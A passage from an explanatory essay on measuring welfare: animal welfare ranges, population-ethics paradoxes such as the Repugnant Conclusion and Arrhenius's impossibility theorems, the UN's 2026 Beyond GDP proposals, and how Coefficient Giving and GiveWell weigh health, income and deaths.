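Grilo found that raising neuron counts to the power of 0.188 roughly reproduces the figures in Fischer's book. This doesn't confirm either method, because Grilo chose the power to fit the book. Neurons also differ in size, firing rate and number of connections, and many may have nothing to do with feeling. But rejecting neuron counts for these reasons still leaves us without an independent measure of how much a shrimp feels.

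At the other extreme, one could give every sentient animal the same range. This applies the zero-one rule to species, so it treats every animal's worst experience as equally bad. Rethink Priorities left the equal-range model out of its final estimates because critics could accuse it of biasing them in favour of animals.

It is also unclear whether hours of pain should be multiplied by a welfare range. The Welfare Footprint Institute intends its categories to be absolute, so that an hour of excruciating pain is as bad for a shrimp as for a human, if shrimps can feel it at all. If so, multiplying the hours by a welfare range, as SADs do, discounts the shrimp's pain twice. But the categories seem relative to each species, because they are defined by what the animal gives up and how far the pain takes over its behaviour. A shrimp that abandons everything to escape may be in the worst pain a shrimp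 can feel, but that pain might still be mild compared with a human's, in which case the adjustment is necessary. The ratios between categories may also differ between species, and then weights taken from human patients would not apply to shrimps.

Grilo thinks comparing a shrimp's disabling pain with a human's is much harder than comparing two intensities of pain in humans, and has suggested that Ambitious Impact also publish figures without adjusting for species. That would extend the institute's caution about comparing intensities to comparisons between species. The unadjusted figures would leave a donor with no common unit for deciding between shrimps and people.

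Combining the published numbers gives very different results depending on the choices made. With Rethink Priorities' DALY conversions and its middle estimate for chickens, sparing a chicken all the hurtful and disabling pain of lameness averts 0.005 to 0.022 DALYs. If a child's death counts as 80 DALYs, preventing it averts as many DALYs as sparing 3,600 to 16,000 chickens this pain. Using the full 90% range for chickens widens that to 1,400 to 2.7 million chickens.

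## Populations of different size

Better barns make eggs more expensive, so a reform that helps hens may also lead farmers to keep fewer of them. Suppose a hen's life is just worth living, at 3 on a scale where 0 is neutral. The reform raises that to 4 but shrinks the flock from 1,000 to 600. Average welfare rises, but total welfare falls from 3,000 to 2,400. If the reform had instead raised each hen's welfare from −4 to −3, with the same drop in flock size, both the average and the total would have risen.

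Programmes for people raise the same problem. A child who survives malaria may grow up and have children who would not otherwise have existed. We can't use Harsanyi's theorem to decide whether their existence is a gain, because the theorem assumes a fixed population, for which the total and the average always rank outcomes the same way.

### The total, the average and the critical level

Suppose a planner can settle an empty island in one of three ways.

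| | Village | Town | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 30 | 2,000 |
| Welfare of each | 80 | 40 | 1 |
| Total | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Average | 80 | 40 | 1 |
| Total above a critical level of 10 | 700 | 900 | −18,000 |

The city ranks highest by total welfare, the village by average welfare, and the town by the last rule, critical-level utilitarianism. Under this rule, a population's value is the sum of (uᵢ − c), where uᵢ is each person's welfare and c is a fixed amount. If c is 0, the sum is total welfare.

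In 1984 Derek Parfit drew attention to what the total implies when populations can be any size. Ten billion people with excellent lives, at 80, have a total of 800 billion. By this measure, 801 billion people at 1 would be better, although their lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and he described one such life as potatoes and Muzak. Henry Sidgwick had already noted the implication in 1874, according to Arrhenius in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*.

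Its mirror image is the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that enough barely bad lives are worse than billions of lives in agony. Thornley points out in *Neutral-Set Views and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that a barely good life and a barely bad one might differ by only two hangnails' worth of pain.

The average avoids Parfit's result, but it can rise when miserable people are added. If ten people live in torment at −80, adding ten more at −40 raises the average to −60, so creating ten miserable lives counts as an improvement. In a happier world, the average can also favor adding miserable people over adding people who are glad to be alive. In an example from *In Defense of Repugnance*, a million people are at 100, and one can add either a million at −10 or two million at +10. The average would be 45 with the first group and 40 with the second.

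Whether a new person raises or lowers the average also depends on people nobody can affect. A child whose welfare will be 50 raises the average if everyone else, past and present, averages 40, but lowers it if the ancient Egyptians were happy enough to make that average 60. Parfit thought it absurd that Egyptology could bear on whether to have children. An average of suffering alone would have these faults too, since adding people who suffer slightly less than the rest would lower it. Total suffering doesn't fall when people who suffer are added, but an empty world would get the best possible score.

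A critical level of 10 keeps the city from ranking higher, but only by counting every life between 0 and 10 as a loss, even though such a life is good for the person living it. Arrhenius (1999) shows in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* that adding ten people at 5 changes the value by 10 × (5 − 10) = −50, while adding one person at −10 changes it by −20. The rule therefore ranks creating one person with a bad life above creating ten people with good lives, which Arrhenius calls a Sadistic Conclusion. The rule also doesn't fully avoid Parfit's problem, because 71 people at 11 still outweigh one person at 80.

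Someone also has to choose the critical level, c. In the hen example, the reform is better if c is above 1.5 and worse if c is below it. Survey results differ even on where the neutral point is, so it is hard to see what evidence could place c precisely enough to show which side of 1.5 it falls on.

Sakamoto (2023) showed that some more complicated formulas avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions while meeting several standard conditions, including a preference for transfers from better-off to worse-off people. But these formulas violate separability, which brings back the Egyptian problem.

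### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Gustaf Arrhenius, a Swedish philosopher, has proved a series of theorems about what any ranking of populations can achieve. One of the simplest, which Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, proves in three lines, uses four conditions:

- **Quality.** Some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, however large.
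- **Inequality aversion.** Take any three levels of welfare and any number of people at the highest. There is some larger number of people at the lowest for which putting everybody at the middle level would be at least as good.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
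- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone in a population better off, while also adding people whose lives are worth living, gives an outcome at least as good as the original.

The theorem also assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive. To see the conflict, suppose the village is the kind of population that quality describes, and that welfare up to 3 counts as very low.

| World | Who lives in it | Comparison | Condition |
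|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 people at 80 | | |
| 2 | 10 people at 81 and 990 at 1 | At least as good as world 1 | Dominance addition |
| 3 | 1,000 people at 2 | At least as good as world 2 | Inequality aversion |
| 4 | 1,000 people at 3 | Better than world 3 | Egalitarian dominance |
| 1 | 10 people at 80 | At least as good as world 4 | Quality |

The first three comparisons imply, by transitivity, that world 4 is better than world 1. This contradicts the last comparison, that world 1 is at least as good as world 4, so no ranking can include all the comparisons.

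The argument does not depend on the number 990. Someone who thinks it takes a million small gains to make up for one large loss can put ten million people at level 1 in world 2, and the argument still works, because the quality condition compares world 1 with low-welfare populations of every size. Better measurement would not remove the conflict either. The conditions refer only to levels of welfare, so the conflict arises even if nobody can say how much better 81 is than 80.

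Each familiar rule avoids the conflict between the conditions by violating one of them. The total rule violates quality. The average and critical-level rules violate dominance addition, because moving from world 1 to world 2 lowers the average from 80 to 1.8 and the total above a critical level of 10 from 700 to −8,200. A rule that ranks worlds only by their best-off person violates inequality aversion.

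Dominance addition is probably the easiest of the four to doubt. An egalitarian may dislike world 2, where ten people are at 81 and 990 are at 1. Anyone who thinks that adding barely good lives can make a world worse has no particular reason to believe that one extra point each for ten people must make up for it.

Arrhenius (2011) answered such doubts in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* with a theorem that uses weaker conditions. Instead of dominance addition, it requires only that, for some number of horrible lives, adding that many is never better than adding people with good lives. It also requires that a slight loss for one of the best-off people be worth accepting if it brings gains at least as large to enough of the worst-off, and that a slight gain for one person not outweigh raising enough others from barely good lives to excellent ones.

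The 2011 theorem also replaces quality with a condition that excludes little more than the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that a world where many people suffer terribly can be better than an excellent one. On the total view, for example, the village is worse than ten people at −80 together with 1,601 people at 1, who have a total of 801. Someone who gives suffering extra weight might accept Parfit's conclusion but reject this one. According to the theorem, even with this replacement, no ranking meets these conditions together with egalitarian dominance. Thomas found a mistake in the proof. The repaired version establishes a slightly weaker result, which Thomas thinks is not much less repugnant.

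One could keep all the comparisons by giving up transitivity, as Temkin and Rachels do, but this would rule out a metric. In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (2022), Arrhenius considers a version of the cycle in which every world is worse than some other. If an act is right only when nothing available is better, a planner choosing among these worlds will act wrongly whatever they choose. Arrhenius finds this implausible because it should at least be logically possible to avoid acting wrongly. The paper also shows that versions of the theorems hold without transitivity.

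### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Perhaps world 4 really is better than world 1. In a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and others said that a theory of population ethics shouldn't be rejected merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion. They added that other features of a theory may be decisive, and that we shouldn't doubt that ethics is coherent just because many plausible principles lead to the conclusion. They do not endorse the conclusion or any particular theory, and they leave open whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable. Two of them worked at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

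They agreed for different reasons, and no single argument in the statement has everyone's support. Some distrust the intuition against the conclusion because people can't picture the difference between a billion and a trillion, may imagine themselves among the inhabitants, and may take "barely worth living" to mean a bad life.

Others think that rival theories have similar implications. Suppose a million people with neutral lives exist whatever the planner does. Adding the village gives an overall average of about 0.0008, and adding the city gives about 0.002. The average therefore also favours the city when there are enough other people.

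A more practical argument is that populations of the required size may never be possible, in which case a theory could imply the conclusion without ever recommending anything repugnant. This makes Parfit's example somewhat less worrying, but we still need to choose a rule, because even with at most 2,000 inhabitants on the island, each rule picked a different settlement.

A popular way to make the Repugnant Conclusion easier to accept is to suggest that the lives of affluent Westerners may themselves be barely worth living, so a vast population of such lives would not be so dismal. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, points out that this makes the corresponding conclusion about bad lives harder to accept. If our lives are barely good, a life that is barely bad may be only slightly worse than ours. Yet on the total view, some number of those barely bad lives would be worse than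 billions of people being tortured from birth to death.

### Parfit's imprecision

Parfit looked for a way to avoid the conclusion for most of his career. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out his original argument for it, which takes many small steps. The argument starts with an excellent world, adds some less well-off people, and then levels everyone's welfare a little below what the best-off had. Repeating this eventually leads to a world where everyone's life is barely worth living.

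In his last papers he suggested that levelling doesn't make the world better, but only "imprecisely equally good". Becoming a writer might be no better than becoming a doctor, and becoming a doctor no better than becoming a slightly less successful writer. It would still be better to be the more successful writer. If the steps in the argument are like this, one can take all of them without the final world being better than the first. (A single imprecise comparison isn't enough to break a cycle like the one in the table, as Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, proved, but Parfit's long chain contains many.)

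The imprecision was supposed to come from a conflict between quality and quantity. When the best-off fall from 101 to 99, they lose a little of the best things in life, such as art or deep friendship, while the others rise from 95 to 99. Arrhenius replies that the others may gain more of these same things than the best-off lose, so it isn't clear what is in conflict.

He also uses a case that Parfit had mentioned and set aside. A life could contain everything good in an excellent life, along with enough suffering to leave it barely worth living. A chain of worlds that ends in these "roller-coaster" lives need not lose any of the best things, so Parfit's explanation doesn't apply to it. Now suppose an equally large population has dull lives, each slightly better than a roller-coaster life. By egalitarian dominance, that population is better than the roller-coaster one. If the first chain is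 sound, Parfit has to accept the world of potatoes and Muzak as well.

### Adding up without the repugnant conclusion

Nebel tries to keep total welfare as the measure by giving each life two numbers, as in one reply to Mogensen's argument. The first number measures important goods. The second measures trivial goods and is used only to break ties between totals of the first. Suppose an excellent life scores (5, 20) and a barely good one (0, 1). Ten excellent lives total (50, 200), and a billion barely good ones total (0, 1,000,000,000). The ten excellent lives are better, because 50 is more than 0. Similarly, if horrible lives have a negative first number and slightly bad ones have 0, no number of slightly bad lives is worse than one horrible life.

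This ranking gives up inequality aversion. In the step from world 2 to world 3, ten people lose everything important so that 990 can have slightly more of what is trivial, and no number of such gains is enough to outweigh their loss. Arrhenius's conditions seem compelling largely because one can get from an excellent life to a barely good one by tiny steps, such as an extra minute of mild pain. If one can, there has to be a sharp break at one of those steps, as on the way down from agony.

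Another objection is that the same problem may arise within the important goods. If these goods can come in tiny amounts, 50,001 people with 0.001 each have more in total than ten people with 5 each. Nebel replies that some important goods may be all or nothing, such as being sufficiently autonomous, or that a life may have to be quite good overall before it has any of them. Both replies depend on what makes life worth living, which Nebel leaves open.

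Nebel also finds the simple two-column ranking too extreme, because the slightest gain in the first column outweighs any loss in the second, and develops a less rigid version. The simple ranking is complete, but it cannot provide a single metric if both columns can take any value, because no rule that gives each outcome one ordinary number can reproduce it.

None of this resolves Taurek's doubt about whether welfare can be added across people at all. Masses can be added, but the hardness of a diamond can't be added to the hardness of talc. In other work, Nebel asks whether welfare is more like mass or hardness, and what it would mean to add one person's welfare to another's.

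### A neutral range

Many people think that creating someone with a reasonably good life makes the world neither better nor worse. But creating that person can't leave the world exactly as good as before at every reasonably good level of welfare. If creating Ana at welfare level 3 and creating her at level 4 were both exactly as good as not creating her, they would be equally good, but level 4 is better for Ana.

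John Broome's book *Weighing Lives* (2004) examines the idea that there is a range of neutral levels rather than a single one. On the version Thornley sets out, one population is at least as good as another only if its total above the neutral level is at least as high for every level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 4, neither one person at 5 nor three people at 2 is the better population, and they aren't equally good either. The three people have the higher total at a level of 0, by 6 to 5, but the one person has the higher total at a level of 4, by 1 to −6. Broome himself treats the range as vague, so that it is indeterminate which population is better.

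This fits the intuition about creating people, but the neutrality extends to things that don't seem neutral. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10, and a policy makes one existing person worse off by 2 while adding a person at 5. The net change is 3 at the bottom of the range and −7 at the top. The policy therefore doesn't count as worse, even though its only effect on existing people is to harm one of them. Adding more people at 5 can offset a far larger harm in the same way. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy".

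Similarly, the hens' critical level of 1.5 lies inside the range, so a neutral-range view does not determine whether the barn reform makes things better or worse.

Thornley adds that even a life with nothing good or bad in it can cancel a benefit. If a policy makes someone better off by 8 and adds one such life, at 0, the net change ranges from −2 to 8, so the policy no longer counts as an improvement. Small differences at the edge of the range also matter. If the range ends at 10, no number of people at 9.9 can make the world better, but enough people at 10.1 can outweigh any number of excellent lives.

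Thornley's alternative places the imprecision within each life. Perhaps no exact amount of friendship or pleasure makes up for a given amount of pain. Suppose it takes somewhere between one and three units of good to outweigh a unit of bad. A life with 10 units of good and 5 of bad is then worth anything from 5 to −5, so adding it makes the world neither better nor worse. An empty life is worth 0 at every exchange rate, so adding one can't offset good or bad elsewhere. Thornley's view seems to explain better why some lives are hard to judge, and it avoids the sadistic conclusion. But a life with only faint pleasures and no pain has positive value at every rate. Thornley claims to avoid only the most worrying forms of repugnance, and on the simple version here, enough of those lives would still outweigh any number of excellent ones.

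## The United Nations' search for a successor to GDP

Governments already judge themselves by both a total and an average. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the market value of what a country produces in a year, and GDP per head divides that by the population. Neither was meant to measure welfare, let alone suffering. GDP rises when people buy more painkillers, but not when a daughter nurses her father at home without pay.

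In the 2024 Pact for the Future, the member states of the United Nations asked for a limited number of indicators that would "complement and go beyond" GDP, that would apply everywhere, and that each country could treat as its own. In May 2025 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed 14 experts, chaired by the economists Nora Lustig and Kaushik Basu, to propose them. "Successor" slightly overstates their task, because the indicators are meant to complement GDP.

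A year later, the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP published its proposal, *Counting What Counts* (2026). It sets out a dashboard (a set of figures shown side by side) with 31 indicators in four components.

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Healthy life expectancy, loneliness, life satisfaction |
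| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Income inequality, women's pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, environmental assets |

Nearly half the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which the UN already tracks. Others still need a lot of work. Only 18% of countries have figures on whether people were satisfied with their last experience of public services, and the biodiversity data end in 2014.

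Few of the 31 indicators come close to measuring suffering. Surveys would ask people whether they felt lonely for much of the previous day and whether they feel safe walking alone after dark, but no indicator covers pain. The experts acknowledged that the dashboard doesn't fully capture mental health, and thought violations such as torture "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics". They also valued the planet for its own sake, but the dashboard has no indicator of farmed animals' welfare.

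### Two indices and no consensus

A dashboard doesn't show whether a country is better off overall if health improves while safety gets worse. The experts saw this as a weakness, since GDP owes much of its influence to being one number that people can compare across years and countries. They recommended developing a few headline indices to publish next to GDP, but after long discussion they "did not reach consensus" on any, and described two only as illustrations.

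The simpler index starts with average household income after tax and adjusts it for inequality. A country that is more equal than a fixed reference level, the global median in some base year, gets a higher figure than its actual income, and a less equal country gets a lower one. The experts listed several ways to measure inequality and left the exact adjustment open. One simple version is

adjusted income = average income × (1 − I) ÷ (1 − I*),

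where I is the country's inequality, from 0 to 1, and I* is the reference level. Dividing by 1 − I* changes every country's figure in the same proportion, so it can't affect their order, and the example below leaves it out.

Two hypothetical countries each have 100 people and an average income of $20,000. In Upland, 99 people have $16,000 and one has $416,000. In Lowland, 50 people have $10,000 and 50 have $30,000.

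| Measure of inequality | Upland | Lowland |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Gini index | $16,040 | $15,000 |
| Income share of the richest 1% | $15,840 | $19,700 |
| Atkinson index, aversion of 1 | $16,530 | $17,321 |
| Atkinson index, aversion of 2 | $16,155 | $15,000 |

The Gini index reflects the income gaps between all pairs of people, and it ranks Upland as more equal. The share of the richest 1% ranks Lowland as far more equal, because Upland's one rich person has about a fifth of the country's income. Users of the Atkinson index have to choose a degree of aversion to inequality. At a degree of 1, an extra dollar counts three times as much for someone on $10,000 as for someone on $30,000, and at 2 it counts nine times as much. The ranking of the two countries reverses at about 1.4.

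Each of these measures is defensible. Someone who dislikes inequality because poverty hurts has good reason to prefer Upland, where nobody has less than $16,000. The experts also worry that concentrated wealth buys political power, and anyone who shares that worry has a reason to prefer Lowland. Calculating all five rows doesn't show which reason should count for more.

The second index would reduce this adjusted income further wherever the country falls short of a benchmark in health, air quality or some other dimension. If Upland's life expectancy is below the benchmark, Upland drops behind Lowland on the Gini version when the penalty is more than about 6.5% of income. The penalty is meant to reflect how much people care about the shortfall. Researchers have estimated this for life expectancy, but not yet for many other dimensions.

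As the experts describe it, this index lowers a country's score for falling short of a benchmark but doesn't raise it for exceeding one. If the benchmark is the median, about half of all countries couldn't raise their scores by helping their people live longer.

### Where the weights come from

Any index with several dimensions needs weights. One option is to set them with a statistical method, for example based on how closely the indicators move together. But two indicators can move together without being equally important to anyone, and the experts warned that this approach hides the value judgements instead of removing them.

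They listed three ways to choose weights openly. The most common is to make them equal, as the Human Development Index does. The UN Development Programme has published this index since 1990, and it combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, explains the reasoning behind its weights: without a reason to treat the dimensions unequally, one treats them equally. (Marc Fleurbaey, an economist, advised the expert group on its headline indices.)

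But the dimensions come in different units, so somebody first has to decide what counts as an equal amount of each. The index gives each dimension a score from 0 to 1, multiplies the three scores together and takes the cube root. For life expectancy L and national income per head Y, the scores are

(L − 20) ÷ 65 and ln(Y ÷ 100) ÷ ln(750).

Because the income score uses the logarithm of income (ln), each doubling of income adds the same amount to the score. These formulas imply a price for a year of life. One more year of life expectancy raises the index as much as an extra $59 of annual income per head in a country with an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60, and as much as an extra $6,500 in a country with an income of $60,000 and a life expectancy of 82.

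Part of this gap is reasonable, because a dollar matters far more to someone living on $1,000. But the year is worth about 6% of annual income in the poor country and 11% in the rich one. If the index used an ordinary average of the three scores, the year would be worth 10.7% of income in both. If it kept the cube root but measured life expectancy from a floor of 40 instead of 20, the year would be worth about $122 in the poor country. All these versions weight the three scores equally. A health minister guided by the index would be following a trade-off that nobody had defended and that few people had probably noticed.

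The second way is to ask experts, officials or the public to agree on weights. This makes the judgements explicit and perhaps more legitimate, but the answer depends on how the organisers ask the question and whom they invite. Oregon's commissioners moved many treatments by hand, and other commissioners would presumably have moved different ones.

The third way is to infer the weights from people's own preferences. Researchers can ask people how they would trade income against health, observe what they choose, or calculate how strongly each is associated with life satisfaction. The second illustrative index takes this approach, which has the advantage of using the values of the people the index describes. But weights based on life satisfaction are ratios between estimated effects, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found these ratios to be much less reliable than the direction of the effects. Even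 perfect estimates would not solve the problem that people want different things.

### When more of everything is not better

Suppose Elif would give up $8,000 a year for one more point of health on a scale from 0 to 10, while Tom would give up only $1,000.

| | Elif | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| First situation | $30,000, health 6 | $29,000, health 4 |
| Second situation | $14,000, health 8 | $24,000, health 9 |

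In the first situation Elif has more money and better health than Tom, so she seems obviously better off. In the second he has more of both, so he seems better off. But each of them finds the two situations equally good. Elif gains two points of health, worth $16,000 to her, and loses $16,000. Tom gains five points, worth $5,000 to him, and loses $5,000. If their own preferences determine how well off they are, neither has become better or worse off, so their ranking can't have reversed.

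An index therefore has to give up one of two principles. The first is that whoever has more of everything is better off. The second is that a person is equally well off in any two situations they are indifferent between. Several economists noticed this conflict, including Brun and Tungodden in 2004 and Basu in 1994, long before he co-chaired the UN group.

In *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian* (2003), Fleurbaey and Trannoy showed what this means for redistribution. In the first situation, an egalitarian might approve of moving half a point's worth of health care from Elif to Tom, since she has more of everything and still would afterwards. Elif would then have $30,000 and 5.5 points of health, which she finds just as good as $10,000 and 8 points. Tom would have $29,000 and 4.5 points, which he finds just as good as $24,500 and 9 points. If they both move to those equally good positions,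 Tom has more of everything, so the egalitarian approves of moving $2,000 from him to Elif. Elif then has $12,000 and 8 points, and Tom has $22,500 and 9 points. Each has the same health as in the second situation but less money, so both are worse off than when they started, even though every step seemed either neutral or fairer.

The conflict doesn't arise if everyone has the same preferences, but even minimal differences are enough to produce it. The Human Development Index avoids it by applying the same weights to everyone, but this means judging how well Elif is doing by somebody else's view of a good life. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, traces this worry to an objection the philosopher Richard Arneson made to John Rawls, who wanted to compare people by their shares of goods that everyone needs, such as income. Using the same weights for everyone overrides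 some people's values, but letting the weights follow each person's preferences seems to turn the theory back into one about satisfying preferences, which Rawls had wanted to avoid.

Fleurbaey looks for a way between the two. One method he recommends uses a person's equivalent income, which is the income that, combined with some reference level of health, they would find as good as their actual life. With a reference level of 9, Elif's equivalent income is $6,000 in both situations and Tom's is $24,000. This respects their preferences and consistently ranks Tom as better off, even in the first situation, where he has less of everything. But with a reference level of 6, Elif's figure is $30,000 and Tom's is $27,000, so she is better off in both situations. The order changes at about 6.4. Fleurbaey suggests using a good or normal level of health, so that the result measures how far people fall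 short of it. That is sensible, but "good" and "normal" could easily lie on opposite sides of 6.4.

### Capabilities and public reasoning

In his capability approach, Amartya Sen instead compares people by what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of their community. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first could choose to eat. Sen has never given capabilities fixed weights. He thinks a society should settle the weights through public discussion.

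In the meantime, he accepts a ranking only if it holds on every set of weights still under consideration, which he calls the intersection approach. A country that does better on all 31 indicators is doing better whatever the weights. Sen thought this could take us "quite a distance". The approach cannot rank Upland and Lowland if both the Gini index and the share of the richest 1% are still under consideration.

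The case of Elif and Tom is awkward even for this cautious approach, since the only ranking that every set of weights supports is that a person with more of everything is better off. Sen can reply that preferences shouldn't decide the matter, partly because people who have been poor for a long time often learn to want little. That reply is strong when somebody has adapted to hardship, but weaker for Elif, who just cares more about her health than Tom does about his.

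Leaving the weights to public discussion is also slow, and a finance ministry has to prepare a budget every year. Sen himself helped to create the Human Development Index despite his doubts about such a crude measure. He recalled that Mahbub ul Haq, who led the project, had persuaded him that only another single number could compete with national income for attention.

### One number, several or none

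Many responses to the expert group's report repeat Haq's argument. Bizikova and Adhikari, who reviewed about a dozen of them, found broad support for the dashboard but disagreement about a headline number. Some commentators thought governments would keep using GDP until they had something equally simple. Others thought that combining poverty, inequality and other concerns into one figure would defeat the purpose of going beyond GDP.

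Fleurbaey thinks a dashboard alone leaves the problem of weighing its indicators to the people who use it. He argues that a minister who has to choose between cleaner air and shorter hospital queues must weigh them somehow, and that consistent choices reflect a ranking that a number could represent. The minister does have to choose, but the argument doesn't quite show that such a number exists. A minister may have no settled view about many pairs of options, and one who gives a goal lexical priority may have a ranking that, like Nebel's two-column one, no single number can represent.

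The best-developed case against a single number is Thoma's *Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Public Policy* (2021). She was responding to a proposal by Paul Dolan, who studies happiness and policy, to judge policies by their effect on WELLBYs, with extra weight for people who are worse off. That extra weight applies only to the distribution of WELLBYs, so the proposal would not fully satisfy the many egalitarians who also care about how wealth, opportunities or risks are distributed.

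Thoma illustrates this with a choice between two policies for a country of ten million people. The first gives everyone an extra 0.002% risk of losing 30 WELLBYs. The second gives a thousand people, who are otherwise typical of the population, a 10% risk of the same loss. The expected number of people who suffer the loss is about 200 under the first policy and 100 under the second, for total losses of about 6,000 and 3,000 WELLBYs. Some people would still choose the first because it spreads the risk more fairly. A measure of final outcomes can't reflect this preference, much as it couldn't reflect Diamond's preference for tossing a coin.

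Thoma's broader objection is about democracy. Reasonable people disagree about the choices behind any single number, such as how much priority the worst-off should get. If researchers present the number as a scientific finding, the public can't easily see those moral choices, and elected politicians will find it hard to depart from it. There are a great many contested choices, so rather than put each one to the public, Thoma prefers to give the public several measures based on different values. This would also show whether some policies do well on every measure.

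This is a good argument against treating one number as the final word, but a weaker one against publishing a number with its assumptions clearly stated. It also applies to dashboards, because somebody chose those 31 indicators, and they don't include the hundred million hens the country keeps.

Fleurbaey makes a similar complaint about lists of domains. He thinks people agree on them only because they include whatever anyone considers relevant. His own proposal is close to Thoma's, since he would give each reasonable school of thought its own index, with a dashboard to explain it. Utilitarians might use average life satisfaction, while egalitarians would look at the living conditions of the worst-off. Libertarians could compare people's income after tax with their income before tax, which can make a heavily taxed millionaire count as worse off than a poor person who pays no tax. Most readers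 will find at least one of these indices perverse, but they will disagree about which. Publishing all of them would show that disagreement, though a government could still quote whichever index made it look best.

Other proposals would use fewer measures. *Progressing Beyond GDP* (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining GDP with an index of living standards in one headline measure. *Beyond GDP* (Alkire, Evans and Foster, 2025) suggests a small set of measures that count how many deprivations a person has at once. Such counts can identify people with several deprivations, which separate national averages can't do, but someone still has to decide what counts as a deprivation and how much each one matters.

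### What governments have decided so far

The choice now belongs to the member states, which began talks on the day the experts published their report. Spain, which was co-leading the talks with Guyana, invited comments in July and received more than 160. A paper sent to governments on 4 September summarised the views. According to the United Nations (2026), there was support for a limited set of comparable indicators with room for national variations, but some wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and some wanted a single index. The talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, with a plan that leads to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

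The expert group suggested that the UN consider setting up a scientific committee to keep working on headline indices. George Gray Molina of the UN Development Programme has said that some people hoped for a single index from the start, and IISD reported that he thinks one could evolve later.

The September paper also suggested that the new measures might one day help decide which countries receive development finance. Suppose a fund gave its money to whichever country had the lower adjusted income. If it used the Gini index, the money would go to Lowland, where half the people live on $10,000. If it used the share of the richest 1%, the money would go to Upland, where the poorest have $16,000.

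## How a large funder divides its money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, uses a measure of welfare to decide who gets money. Its largest donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The staff once hoped to compare all their grants by one figure, such as lives improved per dollar. They now use a single figure to compare grants for people's health and incomes, but farm animals and risks to the long-term future have separate budgets.

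### One unit for health and income

The unit is the "Coefficient Giving dollar", or $CG. According to Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, one $CG is the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The model assumes that a 1% rise in income does the same amount of good at every level of income, so raising someone's income from y to z for a year is worth

50,000 × ln(z ÷ y).

A dollar given to someone living on $500 a year is then worth about $CG 100. Larger gifts do less good per dollar. Giving the same person $500 doubles their income, which is worth about $CG 34,700, or $CG 69 per dollar.

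To value health in dollars, the staff looked at studies of how much income people would give up for an extra healthy year. Most found answers between six months' and ten years' income, or $25,000 to $500,000 for someone earning $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving values a healthy year at $CG 100,000, a figure set when Open Philanthropy doubled the weight on health. It measures healthy years in DALYs, so its unit has the same problem with extreme pain as theirs.

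Suppose a funder could spend $1 million either on small cash transfers to people living on $500 a year or on a health programme that adds a healthy year of life for every $500. The cash transfers would be worth about $CG 100 million. The health programme would add 2,000 healthy years, and their worth in $CG depends on the value the funder assigns to each year.

| Price of a healthy year | Health programme | Cash |
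|---|---|---|
| $CG 25,000 (low end of the range) | $CG 50 million | $CG 100 million |
| $CG 50,000 (before the revision) | $CG 100 million | $CG 100 million |
| $CG 100,000 (current) | $CG 200 million | $CG 100 million |
| $CG 500,000 (high end of the range) | $CG 1 billion | $CG 100 million |

Neither would get a grant. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) set the minimum return at about $CG 1,000 per dollar, half the previous level, so a health programme has to add a healthy year for every $100. A programme that good beats cash even at the lowest price in the table. The price is more likely to matter when a health programme competes with, say, a project to speed up economic growth and both are close to the minimum.

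### GiveWell's moral weights

GiveWell, whose recommendations receive a large share of this money, measures benefits in doublings of one person's consumption for a year. In 2008 its staff preferred to leave the big value judgements to donors and look for the best charities under several definitions of value. By 2017 they were combining their personal weights into one set. GiveWell (2025) traces how the weights have changed since.

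| Outcome | Early 2019 | After the survey in Ghana and Kenya | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preventing a child's death | 48 | 100 | 84 for a newborn, 134 at age five |
| Preventing an adult's death | 85 | 100 | 86 at age forty |

The survey was meant to show what the people these charities serve would choose. In 2018–19 the research organisation IDinsight interviewed 1,820 people on low incomes. *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes two kinds of question. One was used to estimate how much people value lower risks of death, and in the other they chose between saving lives in their community and giving out cash. Respondents valued preventing deaths more highly than earlier estimates had suggested, and they preferred saving children under five to saving older people. GiveWell then asked about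 70 of its largest donors how they valued deaths at different ages. Their answers shaped the current curve, which peaks between five and nine and falls to 12 for people over 80. GiveWell acknowledges that these donors, though easy to reach, know little about the lives in question.

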